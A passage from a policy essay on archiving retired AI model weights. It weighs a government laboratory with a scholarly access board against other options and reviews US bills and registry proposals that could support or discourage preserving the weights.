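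### A government laboratory with a scholarly access board

A government laboratory is the only one of the three that could plausibly protect a model against another state. Some laboratories already guard secrets of this kind, so they would not have to start from scratch. Legislators would fund the archive through yearly appropriations. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a June draft that would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and testing, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The archive's budget would be about 4 percent of that annual amount.

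A new institution is another possibility. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory at the Commerce Department and stresses the need for better ways to evaluate models. Old models would be useful there because staff could test new evaluation methods on models whose faults are already known.

The laboratory would guard the weights. A board of scholars would choose the projects, much as WHO does for smallpox research. Universities and learned societies could nominate the board's members for fixed terms. The laboratory could object only on the narrow security grounds suggested earlier for developers.

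The government has a conflict of interest because it regulates AI companies, buys their products and may want to use their models for espionage or war. It could refuse a historian access to a model that its own agencies had misused. Political pressure is a realistic worry even at a civilian agency. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI center, by then called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns because the center is supposed to be an independent division.

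The laboratory would probably keep the weights safe but gradually stop giving people access to them. A new administration could cut the access budget, leave board seats empty or classify the whole collection. Each step would look temporary, and none would make headlines as deleting a famous model would. Fixed funding for several years and a law that let rejected researchers go to court would help, though foreign scholars would still be in a weak position.

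### Bills and official proposals

No bill before the US Congress appears to create an archive of AI models or require developers to keep retired ones. The closest is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Energy Secretary demand a model's weights, code, training data, interface software and architecture details for testing, which together are close to a complete archival package. A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. At that minimum rate, four or five days of fines would equal the archive's yearly budget.

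But the bill doesn't require the department to keep the files after testing, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. It also covers only systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual steps of arithmetic). The original GPT-4 used about a fifth of that, by outside estimates, so the bill would not cover one of the models historians most want. To turn the program into an archive, Congress would have to add older models, permanent storage and a right of access for researchers.

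*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals that focus on the safety of current models: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The comparison mentions no archive in any of them, but they could still be useful starting points for one. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would be a convenient time to register the model's hash and require a signed escrow contract. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could check that the registered file was the model the public would get.

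A registry might be an easier first step. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that governments collect each frontier model's architecture, size, computing power and training data. Adding the hash, the location of the weights and the name of a successor custodian would cost very little. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also included a public registry, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes it as a list of developers, not models.

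That version could even have encouraged deletion. Its definition of catastrophic risk included risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, and each large developer's safety plan had to cover all its frontier models. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. A cautious lawyer might well advise a company to delete a retired model that earned nothing and could still create liability. Any final law with similar wording should state that keeping the weights offline in an inspected vault is an acceptable way to manage the risk.
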